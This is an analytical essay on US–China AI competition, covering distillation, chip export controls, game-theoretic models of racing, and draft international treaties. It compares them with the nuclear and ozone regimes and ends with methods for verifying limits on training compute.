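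Repair also depends on who controls the model. OpenAI can correct its own agents, but Z.ai can't correct downloaded copies of GLM, so a state that allows the release of open weights has to take most of its precautions before release. Countries without frontier developers have much to gain from such a duty, since they suffer the harm and can't see the tests or the logs. The duty doesn't require the leading state to slow down or the follower to remain behind.

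### Who should give something up

China would lose more than the United States from an equal slowdown. Suppose American and Chinese developers both halved their pace. If China is seven months behind, its developers would need about 14 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans would still be the same distance ahead. Both countries would lose revenue and some of the benefits of faster progress, but China would also lose its hope of catching up soon.

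Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concludes that China will not accept an arrangement that keeps it permanently in second place. An American official worries instead that China would take first place if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei shares this concern, so he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. States with no frontier developer have no frontier work to slow, but a slowdown might make them wait longer for free models or useful medical research.

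China can reasonably argue that the United States, as the leader, should slow down first, because American companies create more of the danger and can best withstand a delay. The United States can reasonably reply that slowing down is pointless if a rival takes the lead. The strength of that reply depends on how fast China could advance without American frontier advances to follow.

### Distillation and who sets the pace

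ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate this. It starts from the seven-month gap between public releases and adds two months for models that American companies keep to themselves. It then uses work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which puts the American laboratories' advantage in computing power at about 16 to one. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

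The evidence for distillation comes largely from American companies. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September, Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. These figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants action against them, and several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

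ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can also read published research, use methods others have already proved, and buy training data months later at a lower price. If this is right, American progress speeds up Chinese progress. If American companies held new models back six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

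Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps by less than people expect. If sixteen times the compute, or four doublings, produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. By that rough calculation, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China and still remain ahead.

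This conclusion weakens Sacks' case against slowing down. He once put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But the estimates behind the conclusion are uncertain. Chinese developers might respond to a slower American frontier by spending more on their own research, and new ways to save compute could make past trends a poor guide to future ones. American companies may also stop much of the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

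Distillation also makes it harder to say who creates the risk. A Chinese developer that copies an American model's abilities and publishes them without adequate safeguards is responsible for that release. But evidence of distillation also supports China's claim that American laboratories set the pace for everyone. The US government can't easily argue that Chinese progress depends on American models and also that an American slowdown wouldn't affect that progress.

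### Why chip controls make safety look like containment

A rival will probably doubt a government's request to slow down for everyone's safety if that government is also trying to hold it back. American policy discussions in the early 2020s were about the misuse of advanced AI in general, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. They then shifted to the risk that China, an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach human-level systems first. In October 2022 Washington imposed sweeping export controls, partly to slow China down.

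The American rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, a practice The Straits Times describes as a potential loophole in the limits on direct sales. Renting chips abroad had been an obvious alternative for Chinese companies that can't buy enough at home. The American government fears that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and its AI. It announced the rule three days before Xi and Trump discussed AI safety in Shenzhen.

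A Chinese official could conclude from the sequence that Americans say AI is too dangerous to develop quickly but want China to develop it more slowly than they do. On this reading, they offer talks but don't offer to lift the controls if the talks succeed. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina supports cooperation on loss of control and incident reporting, but warns that security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

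The language used to describe China adds to the suspicion. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who label it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He concedes that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks that both sides would find it easier to agree on what they stand to lose. Some Chinese researchers already see the matter as a struggle over who controls AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He also wrote that he felt forced to join a cruel race because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, a reason that an engineer at an American company could also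 give.

There is still a serious defence of the controls, because a state that leads by a year can delay a release for safety tests without losing its lead, which a state only weeks ahead can't do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead for this reason, and because they expect it to strengthen the American position in negotiations. They also recommend preparing for international cooperation. Amodei had defended the controls since early 2025, when he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made them more important, so he can say that he did not invent the argument to suit a slowdown.

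According to Domino Theory, Chris McGuire thinks Beijing sees America's wish for safety talks as a chance to win concessions that would help China close the gap. If Washington loosened the controls just to start talks, it would be making a concession to get something China may also want. Other experts argue that talks would require Washington to loosen the controls.

The defence depends on the leader using its extra time for safety. So far no American law requires this, and Trump has described the lead as something to keep, without offering to use it that way. If American companies use a wider lead to advance faster, it brings no safety benefit that China could recognise. One of Fist and colleagues' own criteria for good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries. A rule that treated careful and reckless followers alike would be hard to reconcile with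 that criterion.

Salib suggests that the United States negotiate by threatening to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. Unlike a permanent restriction, this threat gives China something to gain by agreeing. It would persuade China only if the United States could credibly promise not to carry it out once China complied.

### When a follower would agree to slow down

An invented example shows what such a deal would have to change. Suppose the leader has agreed to slow down, and the follower must choose whether to do the same. The follower values a catastrophe at 0, staying behind at 40, and drawing level at 70. If both slow down, the follower stays behind and the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent. If the follower races, it draws level, but the chance rises to 15 per cent. The expected value of each choice is the value of the follower's resulting position multiplied by the chance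 of avoiding a catastrophe.

| What the follower believes or receives | Value of slowing | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared benefits; danger of 5% or 15% | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 0.85 × 70 = 59.5 | Race |
| Shared benefits raise 40 to 65; danger of 5% or 15% | 0.95 × 65 = 61.75 | 0.85 × 70 = 59.5 | Slow |
| Shared benefits raise 40 to 65; danger of 1% either way | 0.99 × 65 = 64.35 | 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 | Race |

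Without shared benefits, the follower races even though it knows that racing triples the danger. It would stop out of fear alone only if racing carried a chance of catastrophe above about 46 per cent. The follower slows down if the leader shares enough medicines, services or access to its models to make second place worth 65. The minimum is about 62.6, so on these numbers the leader has to give up most of what makes first place attractive.

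The same benefits would not persuade the follower to slow if it thought the danger was 1 per cent whatever it did. It would also race if it put the danger at 15 per cent either way, because its expected payoff would be 55.25 from slowing and 59.5 from racing. The follower's choice depends on how much danger it thinks its own racing adds. A government that believes AI is very dangerous but attributes the danger to American laboratories has little reason to restrain its own. The dispute over who creates the risk is therefore also about whether Chinese restraint would reduce it.

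Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains why Chinese companies and officials may hold views like those in the last row of the table. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe AI is far from being able to escape human control. Chinese policymakers seem to agree and put more effort into secure supply chains and wider use of AI. Their most pressing worries are political and social, such as fake videos of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan and users who become dependent on chatbots. Chan asks why they would agree to slow down while trying to catch up if a crisis seems distant.

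Chip controls have two opposite effects on the follower's incentive to race. They can make racing less attractive by lowering the chance that it brings the follower level with the leader. In the example without shared benefits, if a failed race leaves the follower at 40, the follower would slow down if its chance of drawing level fell below about 16 per cent. But controls also keep the follower's computing power low, which on Chan's account makes the danger seem remote. A follower that thinks the danger is 1 per cent whether or not it races would race for even a small chance of success.

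*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models the same incentives more generally. Teams in the model can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team chooses a safety level, which is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the next team.

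The formula comes from the rival's choice. If the leader works at safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it only by accepting a level slightly below *s* − Δ, which is also the rival's chance of a good result. If the rival stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety level to that point before overtaking becomes the better option for the rival.

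Both governments can find support in this result. A larger lead, Δ, makes the leader safer, which is the American argument for chip controls. Lower enmity, *e*, also makes the leader safer, which supports sharing benefits and avoiding hostile language. In the worked example, second place is worth 40/70 of first place, so *e* is about 0.43. Shared benefits reduce it to about 0.07. With a small lead of 0.05, this would raise the leader's safety level from about 12 per cent to 70 per cent. Controls that widen the lead but increase enmity in the same proportion would leave the safety level unchanged.

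In the model, danger can also rise when teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that the effect depends on the conditions of the race. Publishing every benchmark score would therefore not necessarily make the race safer. Warnings about how systems fail, however, can change a rival's view of the danger without revealing how close that rival is to winning.

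A newer model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, as described by The New Indian Express, distinguishes four cases. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In the newspaper's view, Amodei assumes Subversion and tries to prevent it by denying China chips. By its account of the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its supply of chips shrinks.

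Talk of total victory has the opposite effect. When Trump says the winner takes everything, or Bessent says nothing else would matter if China led, they make winning look more valuable. In the worked example, this would raise the 70 and perhaps lower the 40, so the leader would have to share even more to persuade the follower.

Chinese views of the danger may be changing. Chan notes that state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, that Xi mentioned the risk of losing control in July, and that a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control". Chan advises the two governments to acknowledge each other's views of the risks before debating a global slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted them to go further at their September talks by sharing their concerns about loss of control and starting to discuss how to moderate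 the speed of development.

The quickest way to change a follower's estimate is probably to share detailed evidence about incidents, which Liu Chong and Yuyuantantian's demands would partly require. American companies have that evidence because most of the known incidents happened to them. Sharing it would mean less secrecy and some embarrassment, but they would not have to give up any of their lead. Chinese experts would need enough detail to test the claims, since a warning from a company that also campaigns for chip controls is easy to dismiss. The evidence would also have to concern faults that could appear in Chinese systems, or it might only confirm Beijing's view that the danger is American.

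## Draft treaties and what they ask of each side

A following state that would slow down only in return for something will want the exchange in writing. Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties since 2023, though no government has adopted one. Most of the drafts limit the compute a developer may use to train a model, because danger is hard to measure directly. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and they need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make.

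Proposals differ on where to set the compute limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest comes from Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took 66,000 times as much compute as that lowest threshold.

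Four proposals offer very different bargains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calls for the United States and China to lead a halt. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is narrower than the Trump administration's usage. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a halt that begins only when AI comes too close to escaping control. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries and restricting trade with those without certification. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, sets out a coalition of middle powers.

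| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Certification scheme | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research that makes AI more capable | Unsafe training, once loss of control is too close | Civilian AI that falls short of international standards | Work towards superintelligence |
| Who gives up most | The United States in models, smaller states in control | Whoever reaches the danger level first | Countries with weak regulation | The first members, which risk retaliation |
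| What followers receive | Chips, and for China a veto | Time to approach the danger level | Access to certified markets | Joint bargaining power |
| States that stay out | No AI chips, then sanctions and possibly force | Pressure from members | Lost trade in AI products | Trade restrictions, with self-defence as a last resort |
| How it ends or adapts | No end date; a review every three years | AI safety institutes reassess the danger | A new organisation revises the standards | It grows until the superpowers join |

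### Halting training: the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bars members from allowing any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to a technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. By Epoch AI's figures, training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the maximum compute and training GPT-5 took about 66 times, so neither China nor the United States could train a successor to its best models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies could keep running their existing models.

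Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips, running at half their capacity, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore not affect hobbyists, and anyone cheating with one small cluster would make slow progress.

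A limit on compute alone would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. GPT-5 took about 66 times as much compute as the limit allows, so at that rate a developer could match it within the limit in just under four years (3^3.8 ≈ 66). Members would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much more efficient to train, and research into better AI chips.

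Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The draft also presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would largely end the American chip controls that China has wanted lifted since 2022. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and the ban on chip research would stop China from catching up in making its own chips. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that their country would gain chips but still depend on foreign factories for the best of them.

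Under the agreement, other countries would give up more control than the United States or China. Those two would at first be the only members of its governing council. They could admit others but would not have to, and any amendment they agreed on would bind every party. If France joined the agreement, either an American or a Chinese inspector could block Mistral AI from training a medium-sized model.

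The council's need for consensus also weakens enforcement against its own members. The council must approve each challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The two powers would use their own intelligence operations to watch each other, but most countries have no comparable operations.

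Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a state that stayed out. If that state pursued superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members promise in advance not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. The council reviews each one afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

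Critics can fairly object that this machinery would suit an authoritarian government, since it tracks researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would concentrate power far more. This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. The draft accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must enact it now, though the case for the treaty needs both claims.

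Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes inspection harder, because once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors have to monitor how people use chips as well as what they train. They admit that the political will is missing and suggest building cooperation in stages. American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration and public information about risks, then open secure lines between officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of major training runs. The Lima statement and the incident channel belong to the early stages, but the two governments have not agreed to the disclosures or the notices.

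Public support may be easier to win than government support, at least in the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

### Waiting for a danger level

The conditional treaty requires much less at first. Members would audit models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security and management, and promise to halt potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to loss of control. A government that thinks the danger is remote can sign expecting never to have to stop. This suits the Chinese officials Chan describes, who see no imminent crisis, and requires little of a sceptical American administration.

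Existential Risk Observatory proposes that the AI safety institutes decide when the danger is too close. The institutes are poorly suited to that role today because China is not in their network, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to stop work at their request. The parties would first have to build a body that both countries trust.

Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive evaluations. They cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. The Boston trial of novices in a laboratory was inconclusive, which shows how hard it is to get convincing evidence from such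 tests.

The leading state will probably reach the danger level first, when it has the most to lose by stopping, so it will have an incentive to argue that the level is higher, and it can always find an expert who agrees. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on the level while nobody knows who will reach it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends similar preparation for a crisis, with ready-made treaty texts, red lines agreed in advance, and safety institutes with a formal mandate to respond.

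### Certification and the middle powers

Trager and colleagues would let frontier development continue and regulate who may trade in frontier AI. A new International AI Organisation would set standards, check whether each country enforces them on its own companies, and certify the countries that do. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, and it might also stop selling them chips. The scheme resembles international aviation, where a UN agency audits each government's safety oversight and governments inspect the airlines.

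Because the certification scheme sets no cap, the leading state keeps its lead as long as its developers meet the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so American companies would have the most paperwork. Countries without a capable regulator might find certification harder but would gain some assurance about the models their ministries buy. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict the models an army could train.

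Scholefield and colleagues think trade is a promising tool, because earlier research found that treaties on trade or finance tend to work better than others. If the United States and China both joined, few countries could realistically stay out. If neither did, the members would have to give up the world's best models to enforce their own rule, and their companies would complain at once. Open-weight models are another gap, because customs officers can't stop a download and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose.

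The proposal for a middle-power coalition assumes that the superpowers won't be the first to join. Members would accept binding limits and restrict trade with countries that kept pursuing superintelligence, and the coalition would become harder to ignore as more countries joined. As a last resort, members would treat a superintelligence project as a threat to their security. Even countries that supply the chip industry are exposed to retaliation, so the coalition would need enough members at the start to share the burden.

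They would also need to agree on what they are regulating. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions have similar concerns but have written quite different rules. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea combine the definition with a numerical trigger. The coalition therefore can't create a treaty just by combining existing rules. The differences are a smaller obstacle than they seem, though, because adopting a common number is easier than merging 20 bodies of law.

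### What followers learned from the nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known deal between states that had a dangerous technology and states that did not. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members renounced them and accepted inspections of their civil nuclear material. In return they received a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The promise had no deadline, and nobody inspects the nuclear powers' arsenals under the treaty.

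The NPT has achieved a lot. It has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because of American, Soviet and later Russian decisions outside the treaty. But all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have their weapons, and China is adding to its arsenal.

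Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the following states gave up their best means of pressure, the power to withhold renewal. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, alongside promises of a nuclear test ban and progress towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the zone has not been created. After the extension, the states without nuclear weapons could do little except complain at review conferences. Many of them later negotiated the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

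Members of the NPT also did not always do better than outsiders. India never joined and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has survived the sanctions. Iran stayed in, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, shortly after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. A following state could conclude that bargaining power protects it better than membership.

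The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT on the main point, because the leading states must also stop training large models from the first day. An agreement that let American companies continue and barred everyone else would repeat the nuclear bargain. In other respects the draft still resembles the NPT. It gives two states permanent privileges, has no end date, and refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI without specifying how much access anyone will get. A following state that remembered the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 would ask for amounts, dates, and a vote in which it could refuse renewal.

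### The ozone model

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries that used few ozone-damaging chemicals ten extra years to meet each limit. Rich countries had produced most of these chemicals, and poorer ones wanted them for refrigerators. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined.

Even with the delay, China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donor and recipient countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, and without consensus, a decision needs a majority in both groups. Rich countries stopped using the main chemicals by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

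Followers could trust this bargain because they received money while they carried out their duties and had half the votes on how to spend it. They also had good reason to expect rich countries to act first, because the protocol set dates for them to do so. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers without ratifying a new treaty each time, by a vote that requires majorities among both rich and developing countries.

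An AI treaty could copy the fund and the voting rules fairly easily. A poor country needs money for customs officers who can trace chips and staff who can test a model or investigate an intrusion. A committee with equal votes for frontier and other states would address the main complaint about the MIRI council, although the United States and China would probably insist on a veto over changes to the training limit.

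The ten-year delay fits AI less well, because Washington fears another decade of Chinese frontier training, while Indian refrigerators did not threaten the United States. A delay would make sense for countries with few chips and no frontier developer. Kenya, for example, could take three years instead of 120 days to complete its register without endangering anyone. China would need different compensation, such as chips or paid access to American models.

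The ozone treaty also had the advantage that chemical companies developed substitutes at a tolerable cost, so nobody had to give up refrigeration for long. More capable AI models have no substitute, except perhaps narrower systems for medicine or engineering, which the MIRI draft permits.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Rivals might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its work. They call the resulting deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

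A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then quietly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. If each side believes the other would go that far, neither gains by trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by building large data centres away from cities.

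Deterrence is attractive because it needs no shared text and little trust. There is also precedent for sabotage, as the United States and Israel reportedly damaged Iran's enrichment machines with the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a training run will produce a slightly better chatbot or a decisive advantage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government might therefore strike too early out of nervousness or too late out of complacency. Sabotage may also gain only a few months, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre risks a much larger war.

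Nearly all countries would have no part in this arrangement. Brazil, for example, can't credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre, though either power could threaten one in Brazil. States outside the race would depend on the two rivals to judge each other's progress correctly, and would share the consequences of any mistake.

The MIRI draft would back up a treaty with the threat of sabotage. Scher and colleagues include strikes because they think a rule that nobody enforces would fail. They also define what counts as a breach. Members would assume that any unauthorised training run above the limit was aimed at superintelligence, so a government would know what would provoke an attack and could avoid it. A member could still attack in error, because the draft lets it act on "credible evidence" before the council has ruled.

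### When a pause favours the leader and when it favours the follower

Chinese critics can object that a freeze would preserve America's lead, while American critics can object that a pause would let China catch up. Either can be right, depending on where the treaty sets the limit. Suppose the leader's best model has a capability of 100 and the follower's has 80. If both must stop where they are, the gap of 20 becomes permanent. If both may train up to 100, the follower can close the gap within the rules. If the limit is 60, neither may train a replacement for its best model, and the gap lasts as long as those models stay in use.

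The MIRI draft works like the limit of 60. American companies could keep selling the strongest models they had trained before the treaty, while Chinese companies could not train rivals to them, so the objection about lock-in is serious here. It would weaken if American companies had to offer those older models to foreign customers on equal terms. It would almost disappear under the plans that Scholefield and colleagues describe for a joint international laboratory, which would be the only place allowed to train models above a set threshold. The leading state would then give up its lead altogether, so it is unlikely to agree.

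The conditional treaty works more like the limit of 100. If the leader stops at the danger level, a follower several months behind can continue until it reaches the same point. Washington would dislike this, but might accept it if it cared more about the danger than about staying ahead. It could also ask for a rule that all members stop together, which would bring back the Chinese objection.

The American objection is strongest when only the United States pauses. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time such a pause would leave, using a model in which the follower starts six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is progress from its own research, *G* is the gap, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, about 10.6 per cent. The gap starts at about 0.058 on an index where 1 means AI that surpasses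 human scientists in every field. At first, the follower gains about 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062 from learning from the leader.

At that speed, the follower would catch a halted leader in less than eight months. In the model it takes 12, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. This slowdown supports ChinaTalk's view that American progress helps drive Chinese progress, but the follower still catches up in only a year. Gan also finds that some domestic rules lower the leader's risk of catastrophe but raise the world's risk, because they give the follower time to catch up when both systems are very powerful.

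If both countries pause, only secret work can close the gap, so the agreement depends on whether the other side could respond in time. In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret project would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring each side needs to deter cheating. Once a secret project would need less than about 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the agreement works for 18.9 months.

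Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country gains. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Those dates come soon only if members keep installing chips, and the MIRI draft lets the council delay them by capping the number of AI chips that factories make each year. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving China more chips therefore helps with the complaint about lock-in but makes the American worry more reasonable.

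How long the treaty lasts also affects who gains. A freeze without an end date is worse for the follower than one that expires, as the states without nuclear weapons discovered after 1995. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending it completely. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when development can safely resume. He also warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

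Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, while the MIRI draft requires twelve. He chose four months because the fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre, and members would need to be free to leave the treaty before a country outside it could finish one. But short notice also helps a member that wants to leave and race, and gives the others only four months to react. Twelve months is safer if nearly every capable state has joined, and four is safer if an important state is still outside.

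Plan A, by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed timetable from 2026. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. The plan needs the pause to last 60 months, but in Gan's model, matching each other's safety research would sustain it for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would sustain it for 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much as the model assumes, neither country would have reason to begin the pause.

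## How a limit on AI training could be verified

A limit on training is worth little to a government that can't tell whether its rival is complying. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thinks this rules out a deal with China. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry and said that "in this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported.

The United States and the Soviet Union also lacked good verification when they agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and they argued for years over whether Soviet tests had broken the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification equipment,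 cites the 1988 experiment as a model for AI. But the treaty took 16 years to come into force, which is a very long time in AI development. A training run is also harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test, because it shows few signs outside the building, while instruments on other continents can pick up the shaking from a test.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two claims. A country must show that its declared chips do only permitted work, and that it has no large undeclared computing project.

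A developer might report a forbidden training run as a weather simulation, or report it accurately and hope nobody notices that it breaks the limit. A country might run a secret project on declared chips, or build a data centre it never declares. Anyone cheating will choose whichever route inspectors watch least, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a hidden one is easy to build.

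Baker and colleagues would count chips because they are hard to hide in large numbers. Data and code are harder to track because developers can copy them onto a small drive, and electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of training. The methods they consider fall into seven groups.

| Method | What it can detect | What inspectors learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip register | Chips that go missing after leaving the factory | Who owns how many chips, and where | Many records exist, but no international register |
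| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Location and rough size | Usable now |
| Inspection | Missing chips and tampering | Layout and security of the site | Long used for nuclear sites |
| Sampled training records | Training that differs from the declaration | Possibly the model, data and code | Research stage |
| Network and power monitors | Work that the declared runs don't explain | Some of the data passing between chips | Prototypes |
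| Features built into chips | Forbidden or unreported work | As little as a pass or fail | Partly on sale, but not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any breach that enough people know about | Sometimes far more than the treaty requires | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips

A register of AI chips would start at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from manufacture to a declared data centre, because so few plants can make one. Koopmanschap and Barten work for Existential Risk Observatory, which proposed the conditional treaty. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) likewise expect that ruling out secret data centres would require monitors at all the relevant factories and a database run by an international body.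 China makes some AI chips at home, so monitors would have to work in Chinese factories too.

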